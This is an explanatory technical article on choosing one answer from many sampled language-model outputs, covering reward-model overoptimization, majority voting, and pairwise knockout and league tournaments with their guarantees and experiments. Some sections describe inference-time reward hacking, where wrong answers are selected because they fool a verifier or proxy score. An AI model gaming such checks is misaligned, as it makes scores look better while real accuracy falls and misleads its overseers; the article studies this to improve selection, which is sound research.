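# Choosing among sampled AI answers by pairwise tournaments or the model's own confidence

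## Choosing one answer from many, and how scoring goes wrong

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A user asks the model the same question N times and keeps one of the answers. The answers differ because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question soon diverge, and one may reach the right answer while the other does not.

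Each of the N answers is a candidate, and the selector is the rule that picks one of them. Sampling more candidates is easy, so most of the difficulty is in designing a good selector.

### What a larger pool buys

p_gen is the chance that a single sampled answer to a given question is correct. If p_gen is 0.1, all N candidates are wrong with probability 0.9^N, so at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 65% for 10 candidates, 93% for 25 and 99.9% for 64.

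In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an open model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt worked on 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The share of questions with at least one correct candidate has several names, including coverage and pass@N. "Oracle ceiling" is the most descriptive, because an oracle that always spotted a correct candidate would reach this score, and no selector can score higher.

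The formula overestimates the ceiling when given a model's average success rate. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems in the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, its ceiling at ten attempts would be 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. p_gen must therefore be defined separately for each question.

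### Telling the answers apart

In a few fields, a program can check every candidate. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if each step follows, so extra samples can only help. Most questions have no such check. The gold measure is what the user wants, such as a correct answer or code that passes hidden tests. The selector has no access to it and must choose using a proxy.

Developers usually score answers with a reward model, a trained model that reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number meant to estimate the answer's quality. They commonly train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Standard best-of-N scores all the candidates this way and returns the one with the highest score. A judge is a language model instructed to assess answers. A pointwise judge grades one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two side by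 side and picks the better one. Another signal comes from the generator's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigned to each token as it wrote the answer.

A stand-in for true quality can look accurate across questions and still choose badly among answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A pointwise judge that gives all four the same grade leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74. The same judge may still track quality well across questions by grading answers to easy questions high and answers to hard ones low. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a GPT-5 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Using those scores to pick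 one answer in four achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have.

Brown and colleagues found the same gap at a much larger scale. On MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the oracle ceiling from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of their practical selectors, which included reward models, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Why a larger pool can make the choice worse

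With scored selection, accuracy can stay flat as N grows, but it can also fall. Suppose p_gen is still 0.1 and the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, except that 1 answer in 100 is wrong in a way that earns the highest score of all. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the pool contains a correct answer and none of these high-scoring wrong ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N.

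| Candidates (N) | Pool has a correct answer | Pool has a top-scoring wrong answer | Best-of-N returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 59% |
| 23 | 91% | 21% | 73% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 53% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Up to 23 candidates, the extra chance of a correct answer outweighs the extra chance of a fluke. Beyond that, the pool almost always contains a correct answer, and further samples mostly add flukes. The reward model errs on 1 answer in 100 in every row, but a larger pool gives it more chances to err. The score of the selected answer never falls as N grows, so someone watching only the scores would see steady improvement.

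This is called overoptimization, the point at which selecting harder on a stand-in score stops improving the gold measure or starts lowering it. Success collapses completely only if the flukes outscore the correct answers. Suppose instead that the checker only accepts or rejects, accepting every correct answer and the same 1 in 100 wrong ones, and the selector picks at random among the accepted answers. Success then levels off at 0.10/0.11, or about 91%. Iyengar proves both results in general form. Under accept-or-reject selection, success on a question levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Under top-score selection, it tends to the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct, which may be higher or lower.

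### Where the worry came from

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and trained a verifier to estimate whether a written solution was correct. Sampling 100 solutions and returning the one the verifier rated highest helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed this to "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and mostly used 100.

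Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure the effect properly. Human judgments cost too much to collect at the scale this needed, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then selected against the proxies with ever larger pools. The gold reward went up and then came down. For best-of-N the curve fitted

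R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold reward and d measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model writes unaided. (Precisely, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, which for best-of-N equals log N − (N − 1)/N.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with N up to 1,000 and then tested it in advance of the data on a run with N up to 60,000.

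More data raises the peak gold reward, though slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried pools of up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold reward attainable at any pool size grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%.

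A decline is not inevitable. Gao and colleagues point out that if a proxy score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward were itself normally distributed, then selecting on the proxy would waste some effort on noise but would never lower the gold reward. A decline requires worse errors, concentrated where the scores are highest. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the situation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

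The decline also appears in measurements of actual accuracy, with no simulated human involved. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and chose among them with an openly available reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, much like the bottom row of the table above. They then subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer unlike the model's typical output. With this penalty, accuracy fell only 1.5 points on GSM8K, but it still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard.

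The same pattern appears outside text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a robot-control model propose N short movements, scored each in a simulator and carried out the winner. They put known errors into the simulator so they could see exactly when it was wrong. Across all 60 task cases, the robot finished safely slightly more often with 75 candidates (47.0%) than with one (43.8%). But in one group of tasks involving human safety, which they singled out because the effect was strong there, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. A cleaner test replayed saved decisions, first with 5 of the candidate movements and then with all 75, and allowed only movements that the simulator had cleared as safe. The number of decisions that ended in an unsafe movement rose from 95 to 161.

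Unit tests, which accept or reject a program, are the other common check, and accuracy under them usually reaches a ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming problems until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set. Some of the passing programs were wrong, and resampling cannot lower that share, so accuracy stays limited however many attempts a model makes. For weak models, the limit was often below a strong model's accuracy in one attempt. When returning a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often under 10, even if computation was free.

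Better generators do not make the problem go away. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, and a smaller share of their passing programs are wrong. But Iyengar, using the same data, found that the wrong programs they do write are more likely to pass. The share of wrong programs that pass rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the best-known selection method that needs no reward model. It returns the most common final answer in the pool. The answers must be short enough to match against one another, so it works for numbers or multiple-choice letters but is little use for essays.

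Voting can work even for a model that is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If its correct attempts all reach the same answer while its mistakes are spread over many, the right answer still gets the most votes. The handbook reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

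Voting can fail when the model's mistakes agree with each other. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. If the model produces the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, the chance that the vote is right approaches zero as the number of samples grows. With a gap that narrow, the decline is very slow. A vote over 100 samples does about as well as a single attempt, and even over 10,000 the right answer still wins roughly 15% of the time. With wider gaps, voting becomes less accurate than a single attempt at ordinary sample sizes.

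Such questions are common when the model is weak and the test is hard. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 or more answers per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer, by any amount, on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained a lot. So the handbook's claim that accuracy improves steadily with N can be roughly true on average even when it is false for most questions.

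On easier problems, majority voting does well but still misses some correct answers among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran three open reasoning models on 150 questions from recent mathematics contests, with 16 samples each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. The oracle ceiling, which is the accuracy of always picking a correct answer when one was sampled, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time, and a better selector could have corrected only those errors.

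Those nine points are the gain available to a better selector in that setting, and two kinds of selector aim for such gains without a reward model. In tournaments, a judge compares candidates in pairs, while confidence scores rank candidates by the generator's own token probabilities. Neither relies on a separately trained score that an answer could exploit. But both are stand-ins for the gold measure, and choosing from a large pool still means searching many answers for the one that does best on the stand-in. Do these selectors avoid the failure in the table, or does a different wrong answer become the one in a hundred, because it wins its comparisons or because the generator gave every token high probability?

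## The case for knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament compares candidate answers in pairs, drops the loser of each pair, and repeats until one answer remains. Chen and colleagues at Alibaba designed such a tournament for language models and proved that, given enough computation, the chance of returning a correct answer can come as close to 100% as the user wants if two conditions hold for the question. The model must sometimes produce a correct answer, and the judge must choose correctly more than half the time on every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Under these conditions, doubling the pool of candidates always helps, so the tournament cannot collapse as best-of-N did in the earlier table.

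### How the tournament runs

The procedure needs a language model and nothing else.

1. The model answers the question N times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program pairs the candidates at random.
3. The judge, which can be the same model, reads both candidates in a pair and picks the better one. It does this K times. Half of the comparisons show the two answers in one order and half in the other, because models tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt.
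4. The candidate with more of the K votes advances, and a coin flip settles ties. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until one candidate remains.

Every match removes exactly one candidate, so a pool of N always takes N − 1 matches. Each match costs K calls to the judge, and writing the answers costs N calls, so the total is

N + K(N − 1) calls.

For 64 candidates and K = 4, that comes to 316 calls. Calls within a round can run at the same time, so with enough machines the user waits for one answer to be generated and then for log2 N rounds of comparison, or six rounds for 64 candidates.

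The bracket also suits people who don't know how long they can wait. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with four candidates and finding their winner. If there is time left, the program samples four more, runs a second small tournament and compares the two winners. The result is the same as a single tournament among eight, and the process can continue until the user asks for the answer.

### What the two assumptions require

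The guarantee assumes that the generator has p_gen > 0, which is easy to satisfy. A tiny p_gen means the tournament needs a lot of computation, but the guarantee still holds. Unlike a majority vote, the tournament can handle essays and cases where a wrong answer is far more common than the correct one.

The assumption about the judge is p_comp > 0.5. For every pair made of a correct answer y and a wrong answer y′, the judge must satisfy

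P(judge picks y over y′) ≥ p_comp > 0.5.

This condition is much harder to satisfy than it looks, because p_comp is a lower limit over all such pairs, not an average. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall still fails the condition if one particular wrong answer usually beats one particular correct answer. The assumption rules out candidates like the top-scoring wrong answers in the earlier table. Chen and colleagues call the assumption "somewhat restricted and non-robust". Their proofs cover a noisy judge, but not one that is consistently wrong about some pair.

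Like p_gen, p_comp is defined for each question separately, so accuracy across a benchmark is guaranteed to approach only the share of questions that meet both conditions.

Using two models can make more questions qualify. Chen and colleagues imagine a model with p_gen = 0.2 and p_comp = 0.7 on one problem but p_gen = 0 and p_comp = 0.5 on another, and a second model with these values swapped. Each model alone meets the assumptions on only one problem. If each writes half of the answers and does half of the judging, both problems have p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.6, and both qualify. However, by the formulas below, guaranteeing a 95% success rate takes about 9,900 calls when the two models share the work, compared with about 1,200 when the right model works alone.

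### Following one correct answer up the bracket

Chen and colleagues' first theorem bounds the chance that the tournament returns a wrong answer:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log2 N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and ⌈log2 N⌉ is the number of rounds. The formula has a separate term for each of the two ways the tournament can fail.

The first term is the familiar chance that the pool contains no correct answer at all.

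Otherwise the pool contains a correct answer, and the tournament must not eliminate it. In a match between a correct and a wrong candidate, the judge votes K times independently, and each vote goes to the correct candidate with probability at least p_comp. The correct candidate can lose only if it gets half of the votes or fewer. The probability of this is at most exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent trials falls far from its expected value.

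Any correct candidate in the pool has a path of ⌈log2 N⌉ matches from the first round through the final. If its first opponent is also correct, the winner is correct whatever the judge does. If the opponent is wrong, the winner is correct unless the judge's majority errs, and the bound on a single match limits the chance of that. The same reasoning applies to each later match on the path that a correct candidate reaches, even if it is not the one that started. The chance that at least one match on the path goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the second term.

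The proof is strong because it depends on few matches. A tournament of 64 answers has 63 matches, but only the six on the path matter, so the judge can be wrong in any of the other 57.

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose that p_gen is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, and that p_comp is 0.7. A user who wants to be right 95% of the time can allow each term of the bound 2.5%. Solving for N and K, with δ for the permitted failure rate and natural logarithms throughout, gives

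N ≥ (1/p_gen) · log(2/δ) = 10 · log 40, so N = 37,

K ≥ log(2⌈log2 N⌉/δ) / (2(p_comp − 0.5)²) = 12.5 · log 240, so K = 69.

The tournament takes 37 + 69 × 36 = 2,521 calls. With those settings, the pool lacks a correct answer 2.0% of the time, and the six matches on a correct answer's path through the bracket add at most 2.4% to the chance of failure.

Cutting the failure rate in this example from 5% to 1% takes about 4,700 calls, less than double the original number, because the failure rate falls exponentially as calls increase. Harder questions need proportionally more calls, about 27,600 when p_gen is 0.01. A weaker judge raises the number faster, because K grows with the inverse square of the judge's margin over a coin flip. The tournament takes about 9,900 calls at p_comp = 0.6 and about 39,500 at 0.55.

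The small number of calls needed for reliability matters most for long tasks. If a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it would complete the whole job unaided about once in ten billion attempts. Running a tournament at every step, with a failure rate of 0.5% per step, gives a 95% chance of completing the job using about 58,000 calls. This requires the two assumptions to hold at all ten steps.

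### Growing only the pool

The theorem is less useful when K must be small, because its second term grows with N as a bigger bracket adds rounds. With K = 1 in the example, the bound on failure exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Chen and colleagues' second theorem covers this case by fixing K and letting only the pool grow.

Let q be the chance that a correct candidate wins its match after K votes (they write it p_comp,K). With p_comp = 0.7, q is 0.7 for one vote and about 0.84 for five. Let p_i be the chance that a candidate still in the tournament after i rounds is correct, so that p_0 = p_gen. Each survivor of the next round is the winner of a match between two independent survivors of this one. Both are correct with probability p_i², and then the winner is correct. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and then the winner is correct with probability at least q. Adding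 these gives

p_{i+1} ≥ p_i² + 2q·p_i(1 − p_i) = p_i + (2q − 1)(p_i − p_i²).

Since q is above 0.5, the last term is positive until p_i reaches 1, so every round raises the share of correct answers among the survivors. With K = 1 in the example, 1% of the first-round pairs are both correct and 18% are mixed, so a first-round winner is correct with probability 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 13.6%, up from 10%. Repeating this calculation for later rounds gives the figures below, which assume that the judge errs on exactly 30% of comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer, independently each time.

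| Candidates (N) | Comparisons per pair (K) | Calls | Final winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 127 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 85% |
| 8,192 | 1 | 16,383 | 96% |
| 64 | 5 | 379 | 84% |
| 256 | 5 | 1,531 | 98% |
| 64 | 11 | 757 | 96% |

With one comparison per pair, the tournament keeps improving, but slowly. The recursion implies that the failure rate 1 − p_{i+1} is at most (1 − p_i)(1 − (2q − 1)p_i). Once most survivors are correct, each doubling of the pool multiplies the failure rate by about 2 − 2q, or 0.6 here, so halving it takes about 2.6 times as many candidates. The failure rate therefore follows a power law in the number of candidates, which is much slower than the exponential decay possible when K also grows.

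Up to a point, raising K improves results more per call than enlarging the pool. A pool of 64 with eleven comparisons per pair does as well as a pool of 8,192 with one, using about a twentieth of the calls. It also needs fewer than the 2,521 calls from the first theorem, which relies on worst-case inequalities. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote over 69 comparisons picks the wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time, while the theorem allows for 0.4%. So the proofs are a poor guide to how many calls to make. The recursion is a good guide if the user knows p_comp, but the user usually doesn't.

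### An older algorithm for noisy contests

Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as working out when an existing method, the knockout with repeated matches, succeeds for language models. The mathematics comes from the study of dueling bandits, which *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys. In this setting, a learner can only compare options, such as advertisements or search results, two at a time. Each comparison has a random outcome, and the goal is to find the best option with as few comparisons as possible.

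For this problem, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, designed an algorithm called KNOCKOUT. Like Chen and colleagues' tournament, it pairs the options at random, compares each pair repeatedly and advances the winners. Unlike theirs, it saves comparisons by stopping a match once one side has a decisive lead, and by comparing each pair more times in later rounds, when few pairs remain. The limit on comparisons per pair rises by a factor of at least 1.6 each round while the number of pairs halves, so later rounds use steadily fewer comparisons and the total grows in proportion to the number of options. An earlier method needed an extra factor that grew with the logarithm of that number.

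In the 95% example above, raising the number of comparisons per pair from 55 in the first round to 99 in the final would keep the same guarantee and reduce the total from 2,521 calls to about 2,320. The reduction is small because a 37-candidate bracket has few rounds, and early stopping would probably save more calls.

The assumptions behind the two results differ. Falahatgar and colleagues assume that the options have a true ranking and that the win probabilities satisfy two conditions. Define A's margin over B as the probability that A beats B, minus 0.5. Under strong stochastic transitivity, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A's margin over C is at least as large as each of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, A's margin over C is no larger than the sum of those two margins. Given these assumptions, KNOCKOUT needs no minimum gap between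 options. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an option that the true best beats with probability at most 0.5 + ε, where the user chooses ε and δ. For n options, it uses on the order of (n/ε²) · log(1/δ) comparisons.

Chen and colleagues assume only that answers divide into correct and wrong, with a gap between the two groups. They don't need a ranking, and they place no limits on how wrong answers fare against one another. Suppose a judge prefers the correct answer to a plausible wrong one 65% of the time and to a silly wrong one 70% of the time, but prefers the plausible answer to the silly one 95% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, which would require the correct answer to beat the silly one at least 95% of the time. The tournament's guarantee still holds with p_comp = 0.65. Chen and colleagues point out that a third analysis is close to theirs. Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy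 (2017), in *Active Learning for Top-$k$ Rank Aggregation from Noisy Comparisons*, used a single-elimination bracket to find the best of many ranked items.

All of these results assume that repeated comparisons are independent. That is natural for advertisements, where each comparison can come from a different person. Having a language model compare the same two answers again is more like asking one person twice, so independence needs to be tested here.

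### Why comparing should be easier than scoring

This mathematics doesn't explain why a judge would have p_comp above 0.5, or why tournaments should be more reliable than scoring. Chen and colleagues argue that people and language models often find it much easier to spot the mistakes in a wrong solution when they can compare it with a correct one. A judge comparing two solutions can concentrate on the step where their reasoning diverges, whereas a pointwise judge has to find the mistake without that help.

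*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives an example from a Harvard–MIT contest. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations as different. One solution fixes the 7 in place and finds 8 arrangements. Another finds the same 8, multiplies by the seven positions the 7 could occupy, and gets the correct answer, 56. The first solution seems plausible when read alone, but its missing factor of seven is hard to overlook when the two are read side by side.

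A second reason to expect an advantage is that a pairwise judge needs no grading scale. A pointwise judge must give grades that are comparable across answers, and the judge in the four-candidate example gave all four the same grade. A pairwise judge can still call a tie, but it has to look for a difference first.

Chen and colleagues expect the advantage to depend on the task. On engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, accuracy rose well as the pool grew for every model setup they tried. On philosophy questions, one model gained more than the others. Their explanation is that engineering answers contain steps that a judge can check against each other, while many philosophy questions depend on knowledge. A judge that lacks the relevant fact can't get it by comparing two answers, so p_comp may be near 0.5 or below.

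This account is plausible, but their experiments do not test its central claim, that comparing answers is more reliable than scoring them. They compared tournaments with majority voting and left out best-of-N with a reward model, arguing that an outside model would make a fair comparison difficult. They support the central claim with common practice and other people's results.

### What the experiments found

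Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on the full GPQA set of more than 1,000 questions. They used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024, as generators and judges, both separately and in a mixed setup where each wrote half of the answers and cast half of the votes. Pools had up to 64 candidates, with K = 4. On the smaller Diamond subset they also tested GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, with K = 2. They told the judge to compare the two solutions step by step, look for mistakes in each and name a winner or a tie. Asking for a verdict without the reasoning lowered accuracy, especially in larger pools.

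Accuracy rose with the number of candidates for every model. The mixed setup went from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64, and with larger pools it beat either of its two models alone. QwQ-32B went from 60% to 72% with only 16 candidates.

They ran each tournament once and reported no error bars, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The bracket partly makes up for this, since a tournament of 64 contains two complete tournaments of 32, four of 16 and so on, and they could average over these for all but the largest pool. The 55% and 72% figures each come from a single run. Chance alone would give such a score a standard error of up to 1.6 points on about 1,000 questions, and up to 3.2 points on the 198 questions of Diamond. The gains of 10 and 12 points are well above that, but small differences between methods may be due to chance.

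The tournament scored higher than majority voting at the same N in every setup except Llama 3.1. That comparison favours the tournament, which uses extra calls for judging, but the tournament also won the two comparisons that accounted for those calls. In the mixed setup, a knockout among 8 candidates (36 calls) beat a vote over 64. With QwQ-32B, a knockout among 4 (10 calls) beat a vote over 16. Calls are a rough measure of compute, since a judge must read two full solutions each time, but voting scores had nearly levelled off, so more votes would probably not have closed the gap.

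The results for K, the number of comparisons per pair, fit the theory less well. Accuracy barely changed once K reached two for a single model or four for the mixed setup. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low randomness setting they used for judging, under which a judge gives nearly the same verdict each time it sees the same two answers in the same order. Two comparisons then cover both orders, and a third adds almost nothing. The measured gains therefore come from larger pools, and the experiments do not support the exponential improvement that the first theorem derives from repetition. A judge whose verdicts hardly vary can meet the p_comp condition only by being right about every pair.

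To test whether the two assumptions identify the questions that tournaments can solve, Chen and colleagues estimated p_gen and p_comp for each question. For p_gen, they used the share of the 64 candidates that were correct. For p_comp, they used the judge's accuracy in the tournament's comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. They gave later rounds more weight, because the remaining answers are stronger and a win over a weak wrong answer is little evidence that the judge is accurate. The tournament solved most of the questions with an estimated p_comp above 0.5, including some where nearly all the candidates were wrong.

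They then kept only the questions with an estimated p_comp above 0.5 and a pool that was neither all correct nor all wrong, and ran fresh tournaments on them with the mixed setup. Accuracy rose from 55% with one candidate to 80% as the pool grew. Reusing the tournaments that had selected the questions would have inflated the result, because some questions could have passed the filter by luck. But the filter still selects questions on which this judge had already done well, so the 80% doesn't predict accuracy on a new benchmark, where nobody can apply the filter because the correct answers are unknown.

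These models are far behind the current ones, and newer tests are mixed. Guan and Du ran knockouts among 8 candidates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a small Qwen model, with a panel of judges voting on each match. The knockouts got the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, compared with majority voting, a reward model and a panel that approved or rejected answers one at a time. The pools were small, though, and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that one recent selection method gained only modestly on contest mathematics when the pool grew from 8 to 128 candidates. Its distance from the oracle ceiling widened from about 6 points to 11.

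The curve for Chen and colleagues' filtered questions also plateaued, at about 80%, although in theory it should rise towards 100%. It came closer to 100% when they tightened the filter to an estimated p_comp of 0.6 or 0.7. They attribute the plateau to the gap between their estimate and the real p_comp. The estimate is an average over the pairs that happened to meet, but the assumption covers every pair, so a question can pass the filter and still have a wrong answer that the judge prefers to a correct one. A correct candidate that meets such an answer in a knockout is eliminated. Chen and colleagues therefore also designed a league, in which each candidate plays several opponents and one loss doesn't eliminate it.

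## The case for ranking every answer by its record against others

A knockout can eliminate the correct answer because the judge is reliably wrong about one pair. Suppose one of eight candidates is correct. The judge always picks it over six of the wrong answers, always picks the seventh, Y, over it, and chooses between wrong answers by coin flip. In a randomly drawn knockout, the correct answer wins unless it meets Y. They have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in each of the three rounds, because Y is more likely to start in a part of the bracket that the correct answer reaches later, but less likely to survive until then. The knockout therefore returns the correct answer four times in seven (57%), and repeating each comparison does not change that rate.

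If all eight answers play each other instead, the correct answer wins six of its seven matches, and its loss to Y lowers its record without eliminating it. Y wins only about half of its matches against the other six, so it rarely catches up. The correct answer finishes first about 89% of the time, with ties broken at random. This format takes 28 matches instead of seven.

### The league algorithm and its guarantee

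In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the model writes N candidates, and each is compared once with each of K opponents, which a program picks at random from the pool. (In their knockout, K was the number of times the judge repeated a comparison.) A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the program returns the candidate with the highest average. This takes N + NK calls. All the comparisons can run at once, so with enough machines the user waits only for one answer and one comparison, however large the pool is.

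Define an answer's league score, μ, as its average win rate against fresh answers from the same generator. Common answers count for more in this average than rare ones, and an answer that meets a copy of itself scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers to a question into wrong, correct but weak, and correct and strong. They assume that the generator writes a strong correct answer with some probability p_cs above zero, and that

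(lowest μ of any strong correct answer) − (highest μ of any wrong answer) ≥ Δ > 0.

Ranking answers by their average record can work even if weak correct answers lose to anything. A strong correct answer can also lose to particular rivals, as the correct answer lost to Y, provided that its average stays high. The knockout assumes that every correct answer is the favourite against every wrong one, which rules out both cases.

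Given this assumption, the theorem bounds the chance of returning a wrong answer:

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_cs)^N + 2N · exp(−KΔ²/8) + 2N · exp(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no strong correct answer. The other two account for errors in measuring league scores, since a candidate's K opponents may not represent the pool, and the pool may not represent what the generator writes. If neither error reaches Δ/4 for any candidate, every measured win rate is within Δ/2 of the true league score, and no wrong answer can score above a strong correct one. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of each error, and the factor 2N allows for errors in either direction for any of the N candidates.

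The probability of failure falls exponentially as N and K grow together, but the bound can greatly overstate how many comparisons are needed. With p_cs = 0.2 and Δ = 0.2, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success requires about 2,500 candidates with about 2,500 opponents each, or 6.4 million calls. In the example below, which uses the same values, a round-robin of 64 candidates would almost always find the correct answer with about 2,000 comparisons.

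Δ can also be much smaller than the judge's margin in a direct match. Suppose the correct answer and its best wrong rival each make up 5% of the generator's answers, and each beats all other answers 90% of the time. If the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of their direct matches, Δ is only 0.02, because their records differ only in those rare matches.

The assumption must also hold for every possible wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong answer with an unusually high win rate violates it, much as a top-scoring wrong answer makes best-of-N fail.

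### When the league and the knockout disagree

Chen and colleagues use two small examples to show that neither format's assumption implies the other's. In both, the generator writes only three distinct answers. A is correct and makes up 20% of samples, B is wrong and makes up 20%, and C is wrong and makes up 60%. Here is the example in which only the knockout's assumption holds. Each cell gives the chance that the judge prefers the answer on the left.

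| | Against A (20%) | Against B (20%) | Against C (60%) | League score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

A beats both rivals 60% of the time, so the knockout's assumption holds with p_comp = 0.6. But A's league score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.58, while B's is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72. B scores higher because it beats C 90% of the time and C makes up 60% of the pool. Adding candidates makes the league more certain to return B.

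In the other example, only the league's assumption holds:

| | Against A (20%) | Against B (20%) | Against C (60%) | League score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

A now loses to B 60% of the time, so the knockout has no guarantee. A's league score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.72. B scores 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.52, and C scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42. The correct answer, A, leads by Δ = 0.20.

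By the recursion behind the knockout's second theorem, each round with random pairing multiplies an answer's share of the survivors by twice its league score against the candidates still in the tournament. The first round therefore favors the same answers as a league, while later rounds favor answers that do well against the candidates left after the weakest have been eliminated. The table gives the chance in each case that a knockout with one comparison per match returns A.

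| Candidates | A beats B 60% of the time | B beats A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 64 | 44% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 49% |
| 8,192 | 77% | 34% |

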